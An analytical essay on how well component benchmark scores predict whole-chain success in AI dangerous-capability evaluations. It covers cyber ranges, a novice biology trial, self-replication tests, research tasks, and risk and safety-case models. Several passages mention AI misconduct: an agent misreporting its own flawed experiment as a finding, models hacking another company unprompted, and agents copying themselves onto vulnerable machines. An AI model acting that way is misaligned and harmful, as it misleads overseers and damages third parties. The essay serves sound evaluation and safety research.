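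End-to-end tests are least useful for comparing models that fail every task. Epoch AI lists CyScenarioBench scores of zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores are comparable across companies. Gemini 3 Pro, Muse Spark and GPT-5.2-Codex all scored zero, so their scores don't show which was closest to its first success.

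### When two passed tests become one failed test

Three scenarios in OpenAI's own cyber ranges come close to an experiment on combining skills. In Basic Command and Control, an agent must find out which communication channels it can use from a machine it has just captured. In Simple Privilege Escalation, it must use a valid account to move to a new machine and gain more control there. The third scenario combines these tasks by requiring the agent to reach the target through an intermediate machine with an unstable connection, then gain more control of the target.

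OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex on all three scenarios. Each model passed the two simpler scenarios and failed the combined one.

This result is consistent with an inability to combine skills, but OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded in just one of 16 runs. A model that completed each simple scenario 25% of the time would almost certainly pass both. If the parts were independent, it would complete the combination 6% of the time, and there would be a 36% chance that all 16 runs failed. If it completed each part half the time, that chance would be only 1%. Readers can't tell from the pass marks which success rate is closer to the truth. The unstable connection also adds a difficulty that neither simple scenario has.

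GPT-5.2-Codex had OpenAI's best score so far on professional puzzles and a small lead on CVE-Bench, yet it passed fewer range scenarios than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Unlike the older model, it failed both HTTPS Oracle (the faulty-encryption scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex later bypassed) and Financial Capital (which requires an agent to reuse valid accounts and collect login details from cloud storage). The difference could easily be luck, but it's a good reason not to assume that a higher puzzle score guarantees a better result on a range.

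GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve another scenario, Leaked Token, using a route OpenAI hadn't intended. The planned solution goes through an insecure internal messaging service where the agent can create an account. A score based on the planned steps could have failed to count this success.

### A network with no planted route

AISI built a weak route into its earlier ranges for the agent to find, but its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has no planned solution. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on it.

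*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated network that AISI built with SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design. The network imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The agent started on a Linux machine with access to the network but no login details. Its goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the administrator account that controlled the research systems. AISI gave it no other guidance.

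GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

When every run succeeds, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.025^(1/n), where n is the number of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions was therefore probably at least 74%, and GPT-6 Astra's at least 72%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's figure to 62%. The intervals are wide, but the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. If one model succeeded in all twelve of its runs and another failed in all three of its own, the chance of a split like that between equally good models would be only 1 in 455.

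Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians are better guides to what an attacker would spend. Since no completed run failed, the expected cost per success is the average cost of a run.

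GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, using a median of 73.1 million tokens per run. If AISI had applied the 50-million-token limit it used for its harder puzzles, at least half of those runs would have failed, assuming the model worked in the same way.

Irregular's short-challenge scores gave no reason to expect such a difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The models averaged 77% and 84%, respectively, and scored 51% and 52% on their weakest skills. FrontierCyber, another suite Irregular ran, gave a better hint. It tests whether a model can attack real software and hardware with no planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of its 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

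FrontierCyber was probably a better guide to performance on Zero Energy because it tests the same kind of open-ended search. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen agents do in its earlier ranges. A suite of separate tasks can evidently detect that ability if the tasks require it. But nobody could have predicted from scores of 15% and 38% on FrontierCyber that the lower scorer would never succeed on Zero Energy and the higher scorer always would.

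### What the Zero Energy runs left out

A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. An agent could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, then reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI described this as "assumed compromise," meaning that the models began as if they already had a foothold.

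In critical-path terms, the success rate from outside is

P(get a foothold) × P(reach the goal | foothold)

and the twelve successes measure only something close to the second factor. If an agent could get a foothold in one attack out of ten, it would succeed from outside at most 10% of the time, however reliable it was afterwards. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version of the range, which would supply the missing factor. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also assume that the attacker already has access to the network, so none of the three ranges has yet measured a break-in from the beginning.

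AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right choice for measuring what a model is able to do, but the results don't show how often a member of the public could get such help from the released version. The range also ran without some Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. Its software had no security updates from September 2026 or later, and no security team was watching. (What missing defenders mean for real attacks is a separate question from how well the scores predicted these runs.)

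Other test conditions meant the results understated what the models could do. AISI didn't have a person steer the agents, and a larger budget or better harness might have helped. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. So a developer couldn't argue from Sol's failures alone that it was unable to take over such a network.

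### How each rule would have done

The table below compares the scores with the whole-chain results. A question mark means that the published data don't show what result the rule would have given. The critical-path figures are rough because nobody measured each stage starting from the state the previous one left the agent in. They assume 32 equally hard steps for The Last Ones, and one challenge from each of Irregular's three categories for the OpenAI models. Partial credit has no obvious meaning on Zero Energy because AISI had no fixed route from which to list steps. The table omits best-of-several scores because evaluators have published comparable ones for too few of these models.

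Averages ranked the models correctly wherever the table allows a comparison, but they poorly predicted how often a model would finish. Partial credit also ranked the models correctly on The Last Ones. The weakest-link score was nearly the same for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although the newer model did far better on both of the longer tests.

| Model and test | Average on separate tasks | Partial credit | Weakest skill | Rough critical path | Whole chain |
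|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | ? | 50% | ? | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Earlier Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 73% | 69% | ? | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Earlier Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 73% | ? | ? | ? | Never |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, CyScenarioBench | 69% | ? | 49% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CyScenarioBench | 77% | ? | 51% | 41% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, CyScenarioBench | 84% | ? | 52% | 52% | 59% |
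| GPT-5.6 Sol, Zero Energy | 77% | ? | 51% | 41% | Never |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 84% | ? | 52% | 52% | 11 of 11 |

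## Evidence from biology, self-replication and research work

Software can check whether an agent has broken into a server, but in other fields a stage may take weeks of manual work, or only an expert can tell whether it went well. The published evidence from biology, self-replication and research work is more limited than the evidence from cyber ranges. It still shows that performance on a whole task can be better or worse than results on its parts suggest.

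### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial tested people with AI help rather than AI agents, so its success rates measure the people's performance.

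The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, who worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone got a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The tasks, which used harmless materials, stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Graders didn't know which group a sample came from.

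The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Only four participants with language models and five without them did so. The table applies three of the scoring rules to the success rates for the individual tasks.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% |
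| Average of the three | 34% | 29% |
| Weakest task | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| Product of the three | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Completed all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The average was far too high in both groups, and the weakest task gave an upper bound well above the true rate. The product was too low, by a factor of almost three in the group with language models and more than five in the group without them.

Part of the shortfall comes from double counting. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the virus production rate already accounts for cell culture failures. Leaving out the cell culture rate and multiplying the other two gives 2.8% and 2.2%, which are still too low.

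The rest comes from differences in skill between participants. Across both groups, 26 participants succeeded at cloning and 23 at virus production. If the two successes were unrelated, about four people should have managed both, but at least nine did, which would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. Dropouts, who fail everything, explain little of this overlap, because the expected number is still only four or five among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. A statistical model that gave each person a separate skill level also predicted held-out results much better than one that didn't.

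This effect should be weaker for agents because an agent's runs all come from the same model, though differences between targets can also make the runs' successes correlated.

### How planners overestimated the novices

Before the trial, the researchers in effect made a critical-path estimate. For people without language models, they assumed success rates of 53% at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. They also assumed that success at cell culture and virus production would be somewhat correlated, and estimated an 18.8% success rate for the whole sequence. For people with language models, they expected 40.4% for the whole sequence.

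They allowed for dependence, which many such estimates don't, but were still wrong by a factor of about three for the internet group and eight for the other group. The error came from the inputs. Cell culture was about as hard as they had assumed for people without language models, but cloning and virus production were three to four times as hard. Even a sound formula gives unreliable estimates when nobody has measured the stage rates under realistic conditions. Outside experts and skilled forecasters did somewhat better, predicting 12% and 27%, but they also expected a large benefit from AI that didn't appear.

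The language models looked more helpful when the researchers measured intermediate progress. Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, all except the final step of cloning. In that task, they led by 28.6% to 23.7% at the milestone but trailed by 15.6% to 18.4% at full success. They also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average.

The milestone for virus production had a different problem. In the group with language models, ten people reached the milestone and 14 succeeded at the task, so at least four succeeded without reaching a milestone that was supposed to come first. Before they knew who was in which group, the researchers had lowered the pass mark for the task but not for the milestone.

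The trial can't show that language models make no difference. Because so few people finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, but those scores were a poor guide to what novices could do with the models' help. For cloning, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

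The models were from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. Participants also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. The 5.2% is the share of people who completed three separate tasks, and fewer would probably have completed them as one continuous process.

### Errors that ruin a plan

Developers can't run an eight-week trial before every release, so the biology results in their system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models) come mostly from written tests. Many of these tests cover one skill, such as troubleshooting. When a test asks for a whole plan, graders can give partial credit and count critical errors, which are mistakes that would make the plan fail.

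Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with the help of AI models. Those who used Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those who used earlier models, but their protocols still contained errors that would have kept them from working.

Partial credit can be high for a plan that wouldn't work, whereas counting critical errors is a non-compensating rule. But an average count of critical errors is easy to misread. If such errors occur independently, and a plan contains c of them on average, then

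share of plans with no critical error = e^(−c)

If plans average four critical errors, about 2% have none. At an average of two, about 14% have none, and at an average of one, about 37%. A report of "fewer critical errors" could therefore mean a small change or a sevenfold increase in workable plans. The share of plans with no critical errors would be much more useful than the average, and graders who have counted the errors already have it.

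That share underestimates how often people would succeed when they can find a mistake and try again, as the novices did. In the Active Site trial, the median number of attempts at cell culture was three with language models and four without. When the written plan is sound but the work is difficult to do by hand, the share is too high. Nobody has published a study that grades people's plans this way and then has the same people carry them out with harmless materials, so the size of either error is unknown.

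### Self-replication

The first published tests of self-replication measured parts of the process. AISI ran five frontier models on RepliBench in 2025 and found that they succeeded at many components but did not pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. Another suite, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight models and recorded successes in 26 of 40 model-task pairs (65%), but the models' overall replication scores varied widely, from 7.58 to 52.76. Neither result measures how often a model could carry out the whole process.

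In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI agents can do, published a test that combined the stages of self-replication. An agent had to break into another computer, install the software needed to run a model, and start a working copy there. The copy could then try to do the same to the next machine.

| Agent | Model it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
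| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. AISI's 2025 judgment may well have been right about the models it tested, but it would have been badly out of date for a developer who relied on it a year later.

Scores on hacking tests would have predicted these results poorly. Opus 4.6 replicated in 81% of attempts but never completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack, in ten runs. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on AISI's expert puzzles than Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, yet it replicated less than half as often as Opus 4.6. The test environments and tools differed, so these results may not reflect skill alone, but two chains of steps that both involve breaking into computers can evidently differ greatly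 in difficulty.

The test did not require the two leading models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to obtain their own weights, a stage that RepliBench treats as essential. They copied the weights of Qwen, which anyone can download, whereas their own weights are on their developers' servers. If Opus 4.6 could steal its own weights in one attempt out of a hundred, it would replicate itself at most 1% of the time, even if it did everything else perfectly. Qwen doesn't face that obstacle, so its lower success rates are the more realistic measure of self-replication.

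Palisade's targets were also easier than most real ones. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes them as intentionally vulnerable. Live in the Future lists what an agent would have to do outside the test: find vulnerable machines, work out which have enough computing power to run a copy, and avoid software that detects and blocks intruders. The agents were also explicitly told to hack and copy, so the results don't show whether a model would try to replicate unprompted.

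Replication differs from most chains because each success creates another agent that can make further attempts. If every copy attacks m machines and succeeds with probability p, it creates m × p new copies on average, and the number of copies grows if that product is greater than one. This takes two targets per copy at an 81% success rate, four at 33%, and 17 at 6%. The risk therefore depends on the number of suitable targets as well as the success rate, and a low rate provides little reassurance if targets are plentiful.

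Palisade's public simulator shows how much the supply of targets matters. Under ideal conditions, Opus 4.6 would produce 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper bound rather than a forecast. The test measured p on machines chosen to be vulnerable, but not how many such machines an agent could find.

### Research work

Safety evaluators track how well models do research because a model that could do AI research by itself might greatly speed up the development of its successors. Research is hard to grade automatically, so Epoch AI graded models on tasks from its own work, using the standard it applies to employees. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

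In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which is the share of rubric items their output met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). (Epoch's Kelly Hong is not the Hong of the laboratory trial.) A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the evaluation if a person had submitted it.

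The models may have earned much of that 65% on the easier items. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Hong reported a new round in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task, but on one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect from a contractor.

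Anthropic's leading model thus gained 17 points of partial credit in a month without completing any more tasks. That isn't surprising, because completing a task requires meeting every rubric item. If a task has ten items and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time and would have a 20% chance of completing none of 11 such tasks. At 65% per item, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. Zero completed tasks is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.2 was no closer to doing the work than GPT-6.2 Astra.

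Task selection also lowers the number of complete successes. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If evaluators remove each task once models can do it, models will keep failing all the tasks that remain. This is a reasonable way to find out what is still difficult, but it makes "no model met the standard" a poor measure of how much work AI can do.

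The Epoch Capabilities Index poorly predicted the gap between models on Epoch's work tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, and the two tied on the tasks. In November, their successors roughly tied on the index but were 17 points apart on the tasks. With about eleven hand-graded tasks, a difference of a few points would mean little. A 17-point gap is harder to attribute to noise, and a single index number can't show what caused it.

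More attempts wouldn't necessarily help. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a person would probably still have to pick the best draft.

Agents can complete some whole projects. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance work in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and count the project as completed only if the agent's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index was released. Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models had better harnesses, so not all of the increase came from the models themselves.

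### Where the parts misled

The table compares the scores for parts with the nearest available result for a whole.

| Field | Scores for parts | Result for the whole | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work, people with language models | Average 34%, product 2.0% | 5.2% | Average too high, product too low |
| Self-replication | 65% on SOCK, many parts of RepliBench | 81% for the best model, with a stage missing | Unknown |
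| Epoch's own work | 65–82% of rubric items for the two leading models in November | No task up to standard | Partial credit too high |

In laboratory and research work, average scores and partial credit overstated success at the whole task, as they mostly did on cyber ranges. Multiplying success rates from separate tests can instead give too low an estimate, as it did in the laboratory and for GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's longer scenarios. The causes may differ. In the laboratory, the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, while Irregular's short challenges were probably harder than the matching steps in its scenarios. Evaluators should therefore not present such an estimate as a cautious upper limit.

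For self-replication, the 65% on SOCK and the 81% in Palisade's test can't show whether scores overstate or understate what models can do, because different models attempted different tasks. The missing experiment, which is fairly simple, would run one model with one harness on both RepliBench's components and a complete chain built from them. If anyone can download the model's weights, the chain could include copying them.

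## From completing a chain to real-world risk

An agent that completes a dangerous chain in a test can do the work under the evaluator's conditions. How much harm would follow also depends on who uses the agent, how often they try, whom they attack and what they could have done without it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put several of these factors into a formula for the yearly losses from one kind of cyberattack:

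expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

A whole-chain success rate is evidence about only the third factor, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate doubles the harm if nothing else changes. But if the attack also becomes easy enough that twice as many groups try it and each makes twice as many attempts, the harm rises eightfold to $80 million, and a test of the success rate would detect only one of the three doublings.

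### Access, existing skills, defences and damage

An attacker first has to get the model to help. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance of completing the chain by the chance that the attacker gets unrestricted access, though they leave this out of their own estimates because determined attackers could still get round the safeguards of leading models. Including it can change which model is more worrying. If attackers get past model A's safeguards 10% of the time and model B's 60% of the time, a single try at the chain succeeds 1.7% of the time with A and 2.4% with B, even though A is four times as likely to finish once it cooperates. This assumes that the attacker has to beat the safeguards again on every try. Someone who finds a reliable way round them, or downloads a model that has none, doesn't have to repeat that step.

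The risk also depends on what the attacker can already do. CSIS compares an attacker's skills, money and equipment to the rungs of a ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing ones. In one study it cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found that AI had no significant effect on whether they finished the physical work. The two studies tested different people, but together they suggest that a novice with a good written plan still lacks practical skill. An experienced virologist would already have that skill and might gain less from the plan.

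How much risk a model adds depends on what the attacker could use instead. If anyone can already download a model that completes a chain 12% of the time, releasing model A, which completes it 17% of the time, adds five percentage points for an attacker who would otherwise use the free model. For an attacker who would otherwise have no AI, it might add the full 17.

Then there are the defenders, who were missing from the cyber ranges. They can lower the success rate at each stage, and they can also punish failure. Say each failed try has a chance d of alerting them, after which they shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these things happens succeeds with probability

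p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

where p is the success rate of one try. If every failure raises the alarm, this is just p. If only one failure in ten does, A's chance rises from 17% to 67% and B's from 4% to 30%. How quietly an agent fails can therefore matter more than a large difference in how often it succeeds, yet a success rate counts a noisy failure and a silent one the same.

Finally, the same chain can do very different amounts of damage depending on the target. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An agent that can only extort small businesses, at $200,000 in damage per attack, would need a million successful attacks to reach $200 billion. That agent is still a serious problem for small businesses, but one that can disable a power grid might cause severe harm in a single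 attack.

### One pair of models, three attackers

The two invented models, A (70% at every stage) and B (95% at four stages, 5% at the fifth), show how much the choice of threat model matters.

| Threat model | What the attacker cares about | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many weak targets, $40 a try | Expected cost per success | $238 | $982 |
| One guarded target, one try | Chance of success | 17% | 4% |
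| An expert supplies stage five, one try | Chance of success | 24% | 81% |

Model A is more worrying in the first two rows and model B in the third, even though the models are the same in every row and the evaluator has measured both perfectly.

For the criminal with many weak targets, the difference in cost between A and B could determine whether the attacks happen. If a typical victim pays $500, an attacker using A makes $262 per success, and one using B loses $482. At $5,000 per victim, both make money, and the number of available victims may limit the attacks instead.

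The attacker also has to pay the expert. Suppose stage five comes last and the fee is due only when a run gets that far. With B, the runs cost $49 per success, plus one expert fee. That is cheaper than using A alone whenever the fee is below $189. At $1,000, hiring the expert isn't worthwhile with either model, and A is the cheaper choice again. For a single valuable target, even a fee of $100,000 might be trivial. So the question for an evaluator is whether somebody could supply the missing skill cheaply enough for the attack in question.

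### Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework

In practice, evaluators can't look up attackers' costs and skills, so they need a method for estimating them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) start from what each phase of an attack costs a human team and argue that AI is most dangerous where it makes an expensive phase cheap.

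They began by choosing representative attacks. Google had records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI for part of a cyberattack, from researching a target to adding encryption to malware. They used these records and databases of past incidents to select seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, attacks on previously unknown flaws, and two ways of attacking websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

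Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry and the Equifax breach, without AI. For each phase of an attack, they estimated any direct expenses and how many days of work a median Google expert would need. The researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

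| Phase | Average share of resources | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malware or exploit | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Researching the target | 19% | 7 |
| Acting on the final objective | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling the captured machines | 6% | 3 |
| Installing the malware | 3% | 2 |

The third stage matches tests to the bottlenecks, and the fourth combines the results into a score for how far a model lowers the cost of attacks. In a first trial, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 private hacking challenges, with a limit of 30 commands each. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (which includes avoiding detection), 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough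 abilities, but it is now long out of date.

The cost shares help bound how much one improvement can achieve. If AI made preparing the malware or exploit free, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as it does now, and a fixed budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks.

The weakest inference is from solved challenges to lower costs. If a model solves an exploit-writing task in one run out of 16, at $4 a run, each solution costs $64 on average, while a day of an expert's time costs about $2,000. A success rate of 6% could therefore mean a large saving. But a model that always solves one task in 16 and never solves the other 15 has the same success rate, and it saves nothing on those 15. Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a heat map of where costs might fall, but not the time or money saved, which their method requires.

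Defining a bottleneck by cost can also miss steps that stop amateurs. Installing malware took only 3% of a Google expert's resources, but an amateur who can't do it can't complete an attack that needs it. The 13 case studies were chosen for their exceptional impact, so they are weak evidence about which phases stop little-known attackers. The framework is better suited to estimating how much faster and cheaper AI makes a skilled group than to determining whether AI makes an unskilled group dangerous.

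### From benchmark scores to expected losses

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, tried to estimate the probabilities directly. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that covered one step of an attack on a large company, developing and deploying malware. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI, then showed them five Cybench puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams from 7 to 330 minutes. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that puzzle but no harder ones.

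The experts estimated that the criminals would have a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. Even with the stronger model, they expected the criminals to fail at least a third of the time, so they evidently didn't treat a benchmark score as a success rate.

The later study by Murray and colleagues applied this idea to whole attacks, in six steps:

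1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They settled on nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Break each attack into necessary steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do.
3. Estimate the number of attackers, attempts, success rates and damage without AI, from past incidents and threat reports.
4. Choose a benchmark for each factor, either Cybench or BountyBench, which tests agents on real software flaws.
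5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiply them through the formula, which gives a distribution of yearly losses.

The success rates are conditional on earlier steps, as in critical-path scoring. Where any one of several techniques would work, the risk model combines them as alternatives. With the best AI systems of late 2025, estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further with a hypothetical AI model that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, which is a good reason not to track the success rate alone.

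The nine human experts in the main study estimated only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the model's estimates of success rates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' figures for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's.

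This method is weakest at the step from a benchmark score to a probability, because no data connect the two. The ransomware scenario multiplies ten estimates. If each were wrong by a factor of 1.6, about the width of the pilot's 40–65% range, and all were too high or all too low, the total would be wrong by a factor of 110. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about a factor of 4.4. When experts share a misconception, their errors are closer to the first case. This happened before the laboratory trial in biology, when the planners overestimated the success of novices with AI by a factor of eight.

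Some of the estimates also look wrong. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. The AI sometimes predicted a smaller benefit from a model that could solve harder tasks. There was no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so the study inferred phishing ability from hacking puzzles. The scale ends at the hardest task in a benchmark, so it can't distinguish between two models that both solve every task.

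Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and I would expect few readers to be tempted.

The method is more useful for locating disagreements. Two people who reach different totals can compare their factors and see whether they disagree about, say, the number of attackers or the chance of getting in.

### Safety cases that argue from inability

A developer who only wants to show that a model is safe enough may not need to estimate losses, because if the model can't do the harmful thing, the other factors hardly matter. This is the idea behind the inability argument in the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues.

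According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case covers a particular use in a particular environment, and engineers update it from the start of development until the system is retired. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer might divide an inability argument into red lines, each a specific dangerous ability, and give evidence that the model crosses none of them.

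The argument is also a chain, because its main claim depends on every supporting claim being true. If there are ten independent supporting claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

The weakest inference in the safety case is that a model that fails the test can't help an attacker in the real world. Model B's 5% success rate at stage five is good evidence that it will rarely complete the chain alone, but not that an attacker using it with an expert's help would fail. A safety case that doesn't specify the attacker's skills could therefore be sound for one threat model and badly wrong for another.

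Even for an agent working alone, a claim that it is "unable" to complete a chain needs to specify a maximum success rate. An evaluator would need to see about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. Even 1% isn't necessarily low enough, because the 100 criminal groups in the earlier example succeeded 1% of the time and still carried out 50 successful attacks a year.

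A case can also leave out a risk model altogether. A case whose risk models all began with a human attacker would have missed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, even with more testing on the listed tasks, because the models under test attacked another company without anyone asking them to.

AISI calls the template a proof of concept and says that a full safety case would also cover matters such as staff training and the developer's safety culture. It has also said that arguments from capability tests are enough only while models lack the dangerous abilities. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release, but this reasoning no longer works for the hacking abilities of its strongest models.

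### How company thresholds use test results

Under OpenAI's framework, test results help determine which precautions a model needs. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask experts to investigate further. It then weighs all the evidence and advises the company's leadership, so a score doesn't settle the rating by itself. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too.

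The framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools may appear later. This makes it harder to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold than to conclude that it has.

GPT-6 Astra, for example, received the first Critical rating for hacking. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the level. It released the model two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

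Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but this score may overstate its ability. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws.

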